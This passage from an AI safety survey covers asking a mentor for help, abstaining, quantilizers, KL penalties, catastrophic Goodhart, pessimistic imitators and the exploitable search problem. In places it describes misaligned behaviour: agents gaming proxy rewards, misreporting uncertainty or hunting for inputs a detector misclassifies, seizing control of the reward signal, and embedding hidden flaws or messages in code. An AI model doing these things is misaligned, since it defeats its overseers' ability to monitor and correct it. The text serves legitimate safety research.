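The algorithm combines Hedge, a standard learning method, with a check for unfamiliar inputs. Hedge gives each policy in a finite approximation of $\Pi$ a weight. In a random share of rounds, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights to propose an action. The agent then finds the nearest recorded input where the mentor took the proposed action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks for help.

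With one-dimensional inputs, the distance limit is $T^{-2/3}$. For 1,000 trips and distances in metres, that is 1 cm. Suppose the mentor has gone around a vase 29.6 cm from the path and straight past one at 40 cm:

| New vase | Proposed action | Nearest vase with the same advice | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.5 cm | Straight | 40 cm | Acts |
| 40.5 cm | Around | 29.6 cm | Asks |
| 70 cm | Straight | 40 cm | Asks |
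| 30.2 cm | Around | 29.6 cm | Acts |

The robot asks about the vase at 70 cm, although a person would see that it is safer than the one at 40 cm. In the last row, the robot makes a mistake if the mentor would go straight at distances of 30 cm or more. But with $L = 2$, going around adds at most $2 \times 0.006$, or 1.2 percentage points, to the risk.

Local generalization therefore requires both actions to be about equally safe at the point where the mentor switches between them. If going straight were harmless at 30 cm and disastrous at 29.9 cm, the assumption would fail. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They argue that a better encoding would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart. The agent must be able to compute distances in this encoding, though it doesn't need to know the encoding itself.

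Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how much each one can add to the risk. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a robot with 1,000 trips makes about 10 mistakes, each adding at most 2% to the risk, for a total of at most 20%. With a million trips, the distance limit is 0.1 mm, and the robot makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.02%, for a total of at most 2%. The share of trips on which Hedge asks at random falls from 32% to 10%.

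For inputs with $n$ dimensions, the full bounds are

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = O\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\, T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}} \log T\right)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{questions}] = O\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T + D^n\right)\right)$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two inputs. Under the Littlestone condition, $\sigma$ drops out. These rates are slow. With ten dimensions, cutting the regret by a factor of ten takes about $10^{21}$ times as many rounds. Computation is also a problem. With a VC dimension of 10 and an approximation error of 0.0001, Hedge may have to track as many as $10^{56}$ policies.

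### From avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards

The catastrophe bounds compare the agent with the mentor on the same inputs. But in a Markov decision process, an action also affects which states come next. For example, a robot that lets a door lock behind it may never get back to the kitchen, no matter how well it behaves in the corridor.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* therefore compares an agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state but follows a separate path. There are no resets, and the number of states may be infinite. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under local generalization and the same kind of learnability conditions, the average regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an infinite state space with irreversible actions.

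The proof starts with an algorithm that learns to predict the mentor when it sees the mentor's action after every step. It then restricts the algorithm to learning from a random sample of steps and adds the check for unfamiliar states. Finally, it shows that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

That last claim is surprising, since a robot can avoid breaking anything by staying switched off, which earns it no reward. It holds because the catastrophe bound must apply to every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, and the definition of catastrophe can include failing to move to a state that the mentor would reach. An algorithm that satisfies the bound for all these payoff functions at once has to stay close to the mentor's path.

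If the agent's mistakes shift the probabilities of where it ends up by a total of $\delta$, it loses at most roughly $\delta T$ in reward. The shift is of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, so the regret is of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again leaving out logarithms. Reducing the average shortfall to 1% then takes about 100 million steps in one dimension and about $10^{44}$ in ten.

Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one is only guaranteed to match its mentor, even if the mentor's policy is poor. It also has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic in his research agenda.

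### Abstaining when there is no mentor

As more systems are deployed, giving each one a human supervisor may become impractical, and help may arrive too late. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, therefore study an agent that can't ask for help. In each round, the agent either commits, which means following a policy it learned earlier, or abstains and receives a reward of exactly 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent sees a noisy version of the reward only if it commits.

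The agent measures how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from the origin, which stands for the situations it trained on. Committing at the origin has a positive reward. Elsewhere, the reward $r$ satisfies a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast it can change:

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

If $L = 1$ and committing at the origin is worth 0.8, committing at a distance of 0.5 is worth at least 0.3. At a distance of 10, it could be worth anything from −9.2 to 1. Regret is how much less value the agent gets than one that always knows whether to commit.

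Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are so common that the average distance is infinite. Many standard algorithms start by trying every action once, so they can fail this way.

Caution doesn't always help either. Suppose $L = 1$ and all 1,000 inputs lie at a distance of 1,000. Committing might earn 1 every time, or it might lose 999 every time. An agent that never commits forgoes 1,000 in the good case, and one that commits even once loses at least 999 in the bad case. Averaged over the two cases, any agent's regret is at least about 500.

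Their algorithm explores only within a trusted distance of the origin, $\ln T$. It divides this region into small bins of width $T^{-1/(n+2)}$ and commits in each bin until it has strong evidence that committing there does harm. Outside the region, it always abstains, so in the last example it would never lose 999 but would forgo 1,000 in the good case. If each input is an independent draw from the same distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

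$$(L + \sigma^2)\, T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}} (\ln T)^{n+1} + T \Pr(\|x\| \ge \ln T)$$

where $\sigma$ now measures the noise in the rewards. For any fixed distribution, this grows more slowly than $T$.

Suppose there are 500,000 rounds and the true reward is $1 - |x|$, so the agent should commit only when $x$ is within a distance of 1 from zero. The trusted region extends to about 13 in both directions. With noise of standard deviation 1, the agent typically gives up on a bin at a distance of 5 after about seven trials, each of which loses about 4. At a distance of 1.2, it would need about 3,000 trials to give up, but each loses only about 0.2.

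Liaw and Plaut simulated two rewards, $1 - |x|$ and a constant 1, each with normally distributed inputs and with inputs from a Cauchy distribution, where extreme values are common. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations. A standard algorithm for this type of problem did well in three, but had very high regret with Cauchy inputs and the reward $1 - |x|$.

With Cauchy inputs, about 5% lie outside the trusted region at 500,000 rounds. The agent abstains on all of them, even if committing would have earned 1. Because the region grows so slowly, reducing this share to 1% would take more than $10^{27}$ rounds.

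The agent also causes some harm on purpose, because it can find out that a bin is harmful only by committing in it. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is catastrophic for every $T$, since any finite loss becomes small compared with a long enough run. But a fatal accident is unacceptable no matter how long the run is. The model also assumes that abstaining is always safe.

### Whether agents notice that something has changed

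These theorems assume that the agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. Czempin, Trinh and colleagues tested this assumption in CoinRun, the video game in which an agent learned to run to the right-hand wall because the coin was always there during training. After researchers moved the coin, the agent could ask for help at any step, and a mentor then took over for the rest of the level. The aim was to get a high score with few requests. Plaut, a co-author, reports the results in his agenda.

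The baseline was to ask the mentor for help at random at the start of a level. If the agent asks in 30% of levels, it should close about 30% of the gap between its own score and the mentor's. A detector is useful only if it beats this baseline by picking out levels where the agent would otherwise fail.

An ensemble, which checks for disagreement among several networks, did not beat this baseline. Neither did support vector data description (SVDD), which draws a boundary around the training data and flags anything outside it. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors usually have to detect. The theorems require the distance between two situations to reflect such a change, even when their images are almost identical.

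Two simple methods did best, but with only moderate success. In one, the agent asked for help when the probability of its preferred action fell below a threshold. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. If that probability is 1%, an agent that finishes a level in 50 steps has about a 39% chance of asking at least once, and one still playing after 300 steps has a 95% chance. The second method therefore mostly helps agents stuck at the wall without the coin. It works only because reaching the wall is harmless, and Plaut proposes a version of the game in which the wrong goal kills the agent.

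Language models show some ability to recognise risk. Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as web browsers. Telling the models to quit in specified risky situations raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Another language model assigned the scores. The experiment didn't test a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not explain the improvement.

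### Would a misaligned agent ask?

An agent with goals of its own might avoid asking a mentor for help because the mentor would stop it. Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty, but he intends his approach to be part of training, not a way to catch such agents after deployment. The training would make the agent uncertain about its true objective, which would give it a reason to ask, as in the off-switch game.

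This reply assumes that training produces that uncertainty. The CoinRun agent had no hidden plan, yet it ran past the coin, and its action probabilities were only a moderately useful sign that it needed help. In the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues, a fixed rule compares each new state with the mentor's past advice, so the decision to ask doesn't depend on the learned policy's goals. A designer could also keep the rule separate in a real system, but would probably need a learned detector to measure how far a new state is from those the mentor advised on. A capable misaligned agent might then look for harmful actions in situations that the detector misclassifies as familiar.

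## Limiting how far an agent departs from a trusted policy

An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar states must be able to recognise them. A designer can avoid this problem by limiting how far the agent's actions depart from those of a base policy, such as the habits of a careful person. If the base policy rarely causes harm, an agent that stays close to it should rarely cause harm either, though how rarely depends on how the designer measures the departure.

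### Sampling from the best actions

A quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward and picks at random among the best of them. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016). Suppose the coffee robot's base policy has four ways of getting past a vase:

| Action | Base probability | Proxy reward | Probability at $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
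| Wide detour | 60% | 5 | 0% |
| Narrow detour | 30% | 6 | 0% |
| Brisk narrow detour | 8% | 8 | 80% |
| Push the vase aside | 2% | 10 | 20% |

With $q = 0.1$, the robot keeps the actions that are best according to the proxy and together make up 10% of the base policy's choices, and multiplies their probabilities by 10. An agent that imitated the base policy would push the vase 2% of the time, so the robot pushes it 20% of the time. An agent that maximised the proxy would push it every time.

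Let $D(a)$ be the base policy's probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. Since $Q(a)$ is never more than $D(a)/q$, any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative satisfies

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

If an action's cost is defined as the probability that it causes a particular harm, the cost bound limits the probability of that harm. A harm with a probability of one in a million under the base policy then has a probability of at most one in 10,000 at $q = 0.01$. The quantilizer never uses the cost function, so nobody has to know which actions are harmful. The designer only needs to know that the base policy rarely causes harm.

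MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit cost in this way. A policy that satisfies the bound for every possible cost can't give any action more than $1/q$ times its base probability, because the whole cost might fall on that one action. The quantilizer gives the highest-ranked actions exactly this maximum. An agent that looks for a good enough plan might build a maximiser to do the work, but the same bound means a quantilizer does so at most $1/q$ times as often as the base policy.

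Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues say the main difficulty is finding a suitable base policy, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A random action from the policy should be safe, and a random action from its top 1% should probably solve the task. If only one in a million of an engineer's ideas would solve a problem, $q$ has to be about one in a million, and the bound then allows any harm to become up to a million times more likely.

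### Hidden costs and hidden benefits

Choosing $q$ means weighing proxy reward against possible harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the true reward into the proxy reward and an unspecified part. If the unspecified part is never positive and lowers the base policy's true reward by at most $k$ on average, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus $k/q$.

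Suppose $k = 0.1$ and the proxy reward averages 5 under the base policy, 8 at $q = 0.1$ and 9.5 at $q = 0.01$. The guaranteed true rewards are then 4.9, 7 and −0.5, respectively. Optimising to $q = 0.1$ therefore gives a better guarantee than imitating the base policy, but optimising further to $q = 0.01$ gives a worse one.

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset harm in the base policy's average. A barista might occasionally break a vase but also calm angry customers, so the hidden part averages almost nothing. A quantilizer could still break vases without calming customers. If the hidden part can be as high as $c$, the guarantee falls by a further $c(1-q)/q$. With $c = 1$, the guaranteed 7 becomes −2. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, Carey proves that only exact imitation has any guarantee.

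Carey tested quantilizers on modified versions of three standard tasks, using human demonstrations as the base policy. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley, but the proxy reward depended only on how far right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards. In the third, a pinball game, the agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true reward penalised.

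In all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the proxy did well on it but badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than those agents. The quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theorem gave a guarantee only for pinball, because the hidden part was never positive there. That guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas the quantilizers tested were neural networks that had learned to imitate the best demonstrations.

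### Many choices in a row

The factor $1/q$ applies to each choice, so the factors multiply over a series of choices. Suppose a robot stands at a keypad whose six-digit code opens a dangerous cabinet, and the base policy presses digits at random. It opens the cabinet once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that treats each digit as a separate choice may raise the probability of each correct digit from 10% to 100%. Six factors of 10 multiply to a million, so it can open the cabinet on every attempt. If the robot instead quantilizes once over whole six-digit sequences, it opens the cabinet at most once in 100,000 attempts.

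Compounding matters less when each choice carries its own separate risk. With a base risk of one in a million per trip and $q = 0.01$, the risk over 1,000 trips is at most about 10%, whether the robot quantilizes each trip or the whole series. But a designer who doesn't know the possible harms can't rule out a harm that depends on a combination of choices.

Quantilizing the whole series is safer, but it gives up most of the gain in proxy reward. If the proxy reward for each trip varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, choosing from the top 1% on every trip raises the average by about 2.7 per trip, compared with about 0.08 per trip when choosing from the top 1% of whole 1,000-trip series.

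### The penalty in language model training

Developers of language models usually limit departures with a KL penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model, a network that predicts people's ratings, and then adjust the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this adjustment and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives

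$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model gives a flattering answer 2% of the time and an accurate one otherwise, and the reward model scores the flattering answer higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the new model flatters 5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, it flatters 75% of the time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. An answer with a prior probability of zero stays impossible, but a large enough reward can make any other answer likely.

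If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the best policy can't multiply any answer's probability by more than $e^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.2$ this limit is about 148, so the policy satisfies the same cost bound as a quantilizer with $q = 1/148$. This argument fails if the rewards have no upper limit.

Developers can also cap the total divergence, or adjust $\beta$ during training to keep it near a target. The cheapest way to raise an event's probability from $p_0$ to $p$ costs

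$$p \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

If an event has a probability of one in a million under the trusted policy, raising that probability to 0.76 requires a KL divergence of about $10.3 - 0.3$, or roughly 10 nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore permits this increase, and a limit of about 13.8 nats lets the agent make the event certain.

The KL budget constrains a policy much less than quantilization does. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a divergence of at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, and it keeps the probability of the one-in-a-million event to at most one in 10,000. A policy limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats can raise that probability to about 38%. The quantilizer limits the probability ratio for every action, while the KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm, so a policy can depart drastically from the trusted policy on one action if it stays close on the rest.

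The budget also has to cover the whole response. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the expected divergences of the tokens add up. An average of 0.04 nats per token comes to 10 nats after 250 tokens.

### Rare but enormous reward errors

A KL limit could still work well if harmful departures earned too little reward to justify the divergence they require. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

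Suppose the error is heavy-tailed under the base policy, exceeding $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A new policy that produced them in 1% of its responses and otherwise behaved like the base policy would raise the average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the base policy of only about 0.15 nats. If it instead produced errors above one million in one response out of 100,000, the average would still rise by at least 10, and the divergence would fall to about 0.0003 nats.

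Kwa and colleagues prove that, for every heavy-tailed distribution of proxy reward with a finite mean, some policy achieves any chosen proxy reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the base policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy's true reward ends up no better than the base policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

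Light-tailed errors don't allow this. If the error followed a normal distribution, making values above 1,000 standard deviations occur 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats, and a limit of 10 nats would let the average error rise by at most about 4.5 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. For example, if both follow the same normal distribution, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward.

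Quantilizers have a similar weakness. Choosing only among responses whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold is the same as quantilizing with a small $q$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than it, the average true reward returns to the base policy's level as the threshold rises, although the limit on unforeseen costs still holds.

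Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models to see whether errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed in practice. Ratings by one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, of 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, though the evidence from random strings of tokens was less clear. They also searched for texts that Starling rated unusually highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would depart from the chat model by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. These results suggest light-tailed errors, but the tests measured the total reward, not the error itself, and covered only two fairly small models. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of the true reward in practice.

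The negative theorem shows that bad policies exist within a small KL limit, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart because no error can then be large enough to offset its rarity. A policy can still exploit errors below the cap.

### Penalising unusual states

Comparing actions can miss large changes in outcomes, since a robot that locks itself out of the kitchen may differ from the base policy in only one action out of thousands. *Correlated Proxies* therefore compares how often the agent's policy and the base policy visit each combination of state and action. In its traffic example, the policy that hacks the reward leaves cars stopped on motorway on-ramps, where human drivers rarely stop permanently.

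Let $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ be the visit frequencies of the new and base policies. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the agent's probabilities to the trusted policy's, instead of the logarithm of that ratio, so it penalises rare, extreme departures far more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the heavy-tailed example, moving from errors above 1,000 to errors above one million reduces the KL divergence almost to zero but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to 100 million.

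The theorem assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. If $G$ is the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy and $G^*$ its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy, then

$$G^* \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This holds because the proxy reward, in standard deviations, is the sum of $r$ times the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the visit frequencies can raise its average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

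Suppose $r = 0.8$, $\chi^2 = 1$ and the proxy gain is 0.9 standard deviations. The true gain is then at least $(0.9 - 0.6)/0.8$, or about 0.38. With $r = 0.3$, the lower bound is about −0.18, so the policy may be worse than the base policy.

A training method based on the theorem subtracts a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the multiple as the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. If the proxy's standard deviation is 10, the multiple is 6 for $r = 0.8$ and about 9.5 for $r = 0.3$, so the penalty keeps the agent closer to the base policy when the proxy is less reliable.

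The designer has to know $r$, or at least a lower bound on it. Estimating it requires judging the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour, which is easier than writing a reward function that is correct everywhere. The divergence is harder to measure because rare states contribute most to it when an agent exploits them, and a state that the base policy visits once in a million steps will probably not appear in a sample of 10,000 steps.

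### Copying a trusted person

These bounds assume that people already trust the base policy. A language model's base policy is usually a network trained to predict human writing, so the agent stays close to an imitation of people, which may differ from the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how much this difference can weaken the protection.

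Suppose a barista never throws a mug, but an imitator that has watched her gives throwing a probability of 1%. The divergence of the barista from the imitator is only about 0.01 nats, so the imitator has learned well by the usual standard. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the barista, because the agent sometimes throws a mug and she never does.

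An imitator that reasons carefully will make such errors in new situations because it lacks the evidence to rule much out. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an ideal Bayesian imitator with the universal prior. For any program that predicts the person correctly, there is a longer one with the added instruction "once event $E$ happens, act to maximise reward". If the instruction takes 20 bits, the longer program keeps about a millionth of the shorter one's weight until $E$ happens, however long the imitator trains.

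An agent can wait for $E$ and then behave as the longer program predicts. Its total divergence from the imitator is at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, for the rest of its life. The extra code in the longer program has to describe $E$, the reward function and a number needed in the search for a good policy. Golden Handcuffs uses similar programs to make an agent cautious, but here they allow it to act drastically.

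More training data helps very little. As the person experiences more kinds of event, the simplest one that has not yet happened takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. If an agent can get near-maximal reward only by taking control of the reward signal, a KL limit loose enough to allow useful work may also allow the agent to take control.

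They tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student, and a version with further training played a teacher, whose reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned the teacher 0.5. Each conversation had 256 tokens and a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student also said nothing. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silent turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher switched to silence less reliably. In longer conversations with the same budget, silence was at least as common, although the divergence per token was lower. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat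 one about 85% of the time and to the 20-nat one about 89% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats would allow an agent to always do something that the base policy does in only one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably exploiting Mixtral's errors about how people behave. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Cohen and colleagues also discarded one 10-nat run because the agent had learned too little.

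Capping the total change in probability instead of the KL divergence would be worse. With a cap of 10 percentage points, the agent could take any harmful action 10% of the time, even if the base policy were the trusted person's own and she never took that action.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person, chosen in the same way as the plausible set that Bengio and colleagues use for forecasts of harm. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it:

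| | Left of the vase | Right of the vase | Over the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Model B | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Average | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The pessimistic probabilities sum to 80%, and the imitator asks for help the other 20% of the time. If model A is correct, an agent that stays near the average may reach over the vase, but an agent whose divergence from the pessimistic imitator is finite never does.

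If the set contains the correct model, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent's KL divergence from the person is therefore no larger than its KL divergence from the imitator, so any limit on divergence from the imitator also holds for the person. As in the guardrail's theorem, if the prior includes the correct model and the cut-off is small enough, the set very probably contains that model at all times.

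The imitator asks for help less and less often. If we cube its probability of asking at each step, the sum over all time is finite, so the expected number of requests in $T$ steps grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. But nobody knows how to approximate such an imitator with a practical amount of computation. Several neural networks could replace the set of models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is good reason to think the networks cover every important possibility.

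### Many acceptable solutions

An agent can also do harm by choosing among solutions that people would accept. Suppose a programming task has eight solutions that reviewers rate equally, one of which has a security flaw they can't see, and the base policy picks each equally often. An agent that always picks the flawed one gets full reward and diverges from the base policy by only $\ln 8$, or about 2.1 nats, per task. A budget of 10 nats per task would allow this indefinitely, while a total budget of 10 nats would stop it after four tasks.

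The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes how a misaligned system could pick correct solutions that prepare for later attacks or carry hidden messages. Pfau and Irving named this the exploitable search problem in 2025. Checking each solution separately may miss the harm, because it comes from a pattern across many tasks.

One remedy is for the agent to choose at random among the best solutions. It would then pick the flawed program in one task out of eight. If the choices were independent, an attack that needed flaws in ten particular tasks would succeed about once in a billion attempts. Randomising gives little protection against an attack that needs only one flaw.

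Pfau and Irving suggest a game that produces this randomness without anyone listing the harmful properties. Bob secretly picks a test for some property, then Alice writes a solution. Alice wins if her solution lacks the property. If it has the property, Bob wins only if he can write a similarly good solution without it. With unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium is for Alice to choose uniformly among the best solutions. If every harmful solution has a harmless near-copy that scores about as well, at least half of Alice's solutions are harmless.

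No one has proved that players with limited computing power would come close to this equilibrium. A real program has too many acceptable versions to list, and an agent could appear to randomise by renaming variables while keeping the flaw. Forcing the choice by requiring each solution to match a random code is also impractical, because a $k$-bit code takes about $2^k$ attempts to match and $k$ might have to be in the thousands.

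The game could make a harmless agent worse. If half of the best solutions contain flaws, an agent that always writes clean code is predictable, and Bob can beat it by testing for the absence of a flaw. Training would then push the agent to write flawed code half the time. AISI lists several alternatives that researchers have yet to test for this purpose, including KL penalties and methods that reward variety. Researchers also still lack a simple benchmark that would reveal the problem.

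## How much information a safe reward function must contain

An agent that has to stay close to a trusted policy can't improve on it much. Removing this limit would be safe if the reward function were good enough to maximise outright. Several theorems concern how good it would have to be, and one expresses this requirement in bits of information.

### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by $L$ attributes that a person cares about. The robot's proxy reward counts only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so eventually the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

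Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Optimisation helps at first, and the total is 20 when all four attributes reach 5. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that every choice of two attributes for the proxy eventually led to a loss of true utility.

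The loss can be much larger if an omitted attribute can fall a long way. Suppose a coffee robot's speed $x$ and the kitchen's cleanliness $y$ both start at 0 and must satisfy $e^x + e^y \le 2$, and the owner's utility is $x + y$. A robot rewarded only for speed can never raise $x$ above about 0.69, but it keeps lowering $y$ for ever smaller gains in speed. The owner's utility ends at about −0.5 if cleanliness can't fall below −1, and at about −99.3 if it can fall to −100.

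Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove an exact condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy can leave the person arbitrarily badly off. For every $u$, the set of physically possible states worth at least $u$ to the person must be compact, which here means that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity within the set. This condition holds if and only if, for any proxy that rises continuously with each attribute it counts, any $u$ and any omitted attribute, fully optimising the proxy leaves the person in a state worth $u$ or less, provided that the omitted attribute's lowest possible value is low enough.

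The condition fails if some trade stays worthwhile forever. If each extra unit of speed always reduced cleanliness by one unit but was worth two units of cleanliness to the owner, she would keep gaining as the kitchen got dirtier. Diminishing returns usually prevent this. The requirement of a low enough floor fails more often. A robot can break a vase only once, so if the vase is the only thing missing from the reward and is worth 3 to its owner, she loses at most 3 from the omission.

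### Proxies that never mislead

Skalse and colleagues proved that if a proxy reward never ranks any two randomised policies in the wrong order, it must either be constant or rank every pair exactly as the true reward does.

The argument is short if the agent can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, and that neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both and another is worst under both, and the agent can mix them by following the best with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. If, for example, a third policy is worth as much as the mixture with $\lambda = 0.4$ under the proxy and the mixture with $\lambda = 0.6$ under the true reward, then the mixture with $\lambda = 0.5$ beats it under the proxy and loses to it under the true reward, which contradicts the assumption. The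 same contradiction arises for any two different values of $\lambda$, so every policy must match the same mixture under both rewards, and the two rankings are identical.

For policies that depend only on the current state, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Their theorem covers finitely many states and actions and any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all those whose action probabilities differ only slightly from its own. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that almost always take the same action in a given state, because both sets contain open sets.

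This result does not apply to finite sets of policies, for which there is always a proxy that never misleads and is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. That proxy may not be much simpler than the true reward, though. An environment with two states and two actions has four policies that don't randomise. Skalse and colleagues found that a simplified reward could ignore the difference between one pair of them, but treating any three as equal made the reward constant. Small changes in the true values can also make a proxy misleading. If cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, a proxy worth 1 per room never misleads a robot that doesn't randomise. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy gives more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, truly worth 2.5, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

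*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee that covers only two policies, the optimal policy for the repaired proxy and a reference policy. This is far weaker than a guarantee over all policies, but it covers the comparison that matters most to a designer deciding whether to replace the reference policy.

The requirement that a proxy reward never be misleading applies even to policies that training would never find. It is more useful to ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for a capable agent to get an acceptable result.

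### A designer who describes preferences in bits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a designer whose true reward $r^*$ gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy $\hat r$ before anyone knows which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns everything about its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. Their theorem does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating a person.

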